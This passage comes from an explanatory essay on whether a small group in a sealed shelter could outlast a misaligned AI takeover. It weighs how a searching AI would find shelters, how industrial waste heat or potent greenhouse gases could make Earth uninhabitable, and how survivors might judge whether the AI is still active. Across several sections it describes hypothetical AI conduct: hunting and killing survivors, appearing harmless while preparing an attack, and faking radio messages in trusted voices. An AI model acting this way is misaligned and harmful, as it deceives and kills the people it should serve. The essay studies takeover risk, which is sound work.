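A desk searcher would have to spend substantial resources on visits, and it might not think a few survivors were worth it. A field searcher would need hardly any motive. However, Redwood Research points out that people and organisations almost never act on extremely small priorities that are unlike anything else they are doing, even when acting would take very little effort. Redwood gives this as a reason why an AI with a slight wish to save people might fail to save them, but it might also keep an AI with a slight wish to kill the last survivors from doing so.

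A searcher must also decide when to stop. If it starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a shelter exists, one sweep that finds nothing cuts this to about 5 per cent and a second to 0.25 per cent, at which point it might reasonably stop. But if half of all shelters have no vent that a thermal camera can detect, the first empty sweep leaves a 34 per cent chance that a shelter exists, and the second barely changes it. A careful AI would then switch to other sensors, and it could also wait for better ones to become cheap.

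It could also wait for the door to open, since the shelter has food for only ten years.

### A planet where hiding does not help

AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* accepts that an AI might ignore remote groups who posed no threat, but argues that they would die anyway. A misaligned AI with uncontested control could expand its industry until it covered the Earth in infrastructure, scorched the surface with waste heat or took the planet apart for materials. Most ways an AI might rearrange the world would leave people nowhere to live.

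This is an argument, but the waste heat can be estimated. Warming the Earth's surface by 10 °C takes very roughly 12 extra watts per square metre, or about 6,000 terawatts across the planet. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and an economy that started there and doubled its energy use every year would reach 6,000 in a little over eight years. The oceans would delay the full warming by decades, but energy use would keep doubling during that time.

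The amount of added heat depends on the energy source. Reactors and power beamed down from space add heat that the Earth would not otherwise have had. Solar panels add much less because they mostly use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. They add more where they cover bright surfaces that would have reflected the sunlight, such as the icecaps, where AI 2027 places some of them.

An AI could also heat the planet faster and on purpose. Vermeer's team found that a few hundred million tonnes of the most powerful greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans. The gases would last for hundreds or thousands of years. Fifty metres of rock would keep out the warmth for decades, but a shelter would still have to draw in hot air from outside and get rid of its own heat, and its occupants could not farm when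 their food ran out.

AISafety.info says its conclusion could fail if, for example, someone stops the takeover partway or the AI cares a little about people, perhaps because of a deal. Redwood Research adds that an AI might not want to grow fast. It also guesses that preserving the Earth's environment would take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, so whether the Earth becomes uninhabitable depends partly on what the AI wants. If growth continues unchecked, hiding protects people only until industry reaches their shelters.

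### If the AI does not win cleanly

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, disputes the assumption that an AI's initial attack would kill almost everyone. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that the scenario gives one AI almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. If medicine has cured ageing by 2029, he argues, other people should also have good defences against disease by then. Even with technology now in development, he estimates that better air cleaning, rapid testing and stronger immune systems could together cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. The attack would still be terrible, but it probably wouldn't wipe out humanity. A high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI already in a comfortable position from attacking.

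Buterin sets three conditions: local authorities must control physical security, the AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody tries to resist. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, doubts that they would hold. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) argues that the companies able to build these defences would by then be relying on the same misaligned AIs, which could quietly neglect the most important defences, and that a country whose power grid resisted hacking would still have to defeat an army of robots. But he concedes that real events would be less tidy than his scenario and could look more like "a messy war".

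A messy war would make the shelter harder to find, because the AI would have fewer drones to spare and the shelter would be one of thousands of unusual underground sites. But the war would also give the AI a much stronger reason to hunt for bunkers, since some would contain generals or computers running a rival AI. From outside, a bunker full of families might look like a command post, so the AI could kill the 100 people by mistake.

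### Coming out

The occupants of a shelter meant for recovery must eventually come out, and they then lose most of their protection because farming is much more visible than staying underground.

If each person needs 0.3 hectares of crops, the group must clear 30 hectares, 40 times the area of the spoil heap from digging the shelter. Those fields would fill more than 300 of Landsat's coarse pixels. They would also change colour with the seasons and be there again the next year, so cloud could not hide them for long. A passing helicopter crew discovered the Lykovs, a family of hermits, by spotting their single garden.

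The group would also have to grow. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, though he does not rule out fewer. A forecasting tournament that AISafety.info quotes counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left, so by that definition the shelter would not have prevented extinction. At a growth rate of 2 per cent a year, 100 people would need about 170 years to become 3,000. If farming in the open carried even a 1 per cent risk of discovery each year, they would have an 18 per cent chance of reaching that number unnoticed. They could grow faster by joining other survivors, but they would first have to find them, probably by radio.

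In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, a reader called Viliam argues that it wouldn't matter if hidden people survived underground for decades, because "the moment they try to do anything, they will reveal themselves" and the AI will bomb them. This assumes that the AI is still watching and still hostile. The more hopeful forecasters that AISafety.info describes think the AI might leave remote people alone, but only as long as they did not start rebuilding civilisation. On that view, survivors could live openly as small farmers for as long as the AI let them, but would be in danger once they began to recover.

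### Is anything still searching?

Before opening the door, the occupants would want to know whether the AI had broken down, left or lost interest. They could listen to the radio without giving themselves away, but they would learn little from silence because machines can communicate through cables and narrow laser beams. Suppose the occupants think there is a 50 per cent chance that the AI is still searching, and an 80 per cent chance that they would hear nothing for a year if it were. A year of silence should then lower their estimate that it is still searching only to 44 per cent.

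Satellites would be more informative. Satellite-navigation systems such as GPS rely on regular corrections from the ground, and without them the error could grow to kilometres within months. If a receiver still gave the shelter's known position after ten years, something would have to be maintaining the satellites. The big communications constellations orbit low enough to fall within about five years if nobody maintains them. If their usual lines of moving lights were still visible in the night sky after ten years, something must have replaced the satellites.

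The opposite results would be much weaker evidence. A dead navigation system and an empty sky would show that human systems had failed, but an AI with drones on every hill might not need them. Quiet would not be reassuring either. In AI 2027, people trust the AI more with each week that it does nothing hostile, while it prepares to kill them.

The group could send someone out to look. If the scout never returned, the others would know something had gone wrong, though perhaps not what. A safe return would be harder to interpret, because a searcher might leave the scout unharmed in order to follow them home, as American agents did with bin Laden's courier.

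The occupants might hear a radio announcement that the danger was over, but an AI could fake one in a voice they knew. If they distrusted every message like this, they could dismiss true reports, as Onoda did for decades. Onoda could steal rice while he held out, but the 100 people would have to decide by the time their ten years of food ran out.
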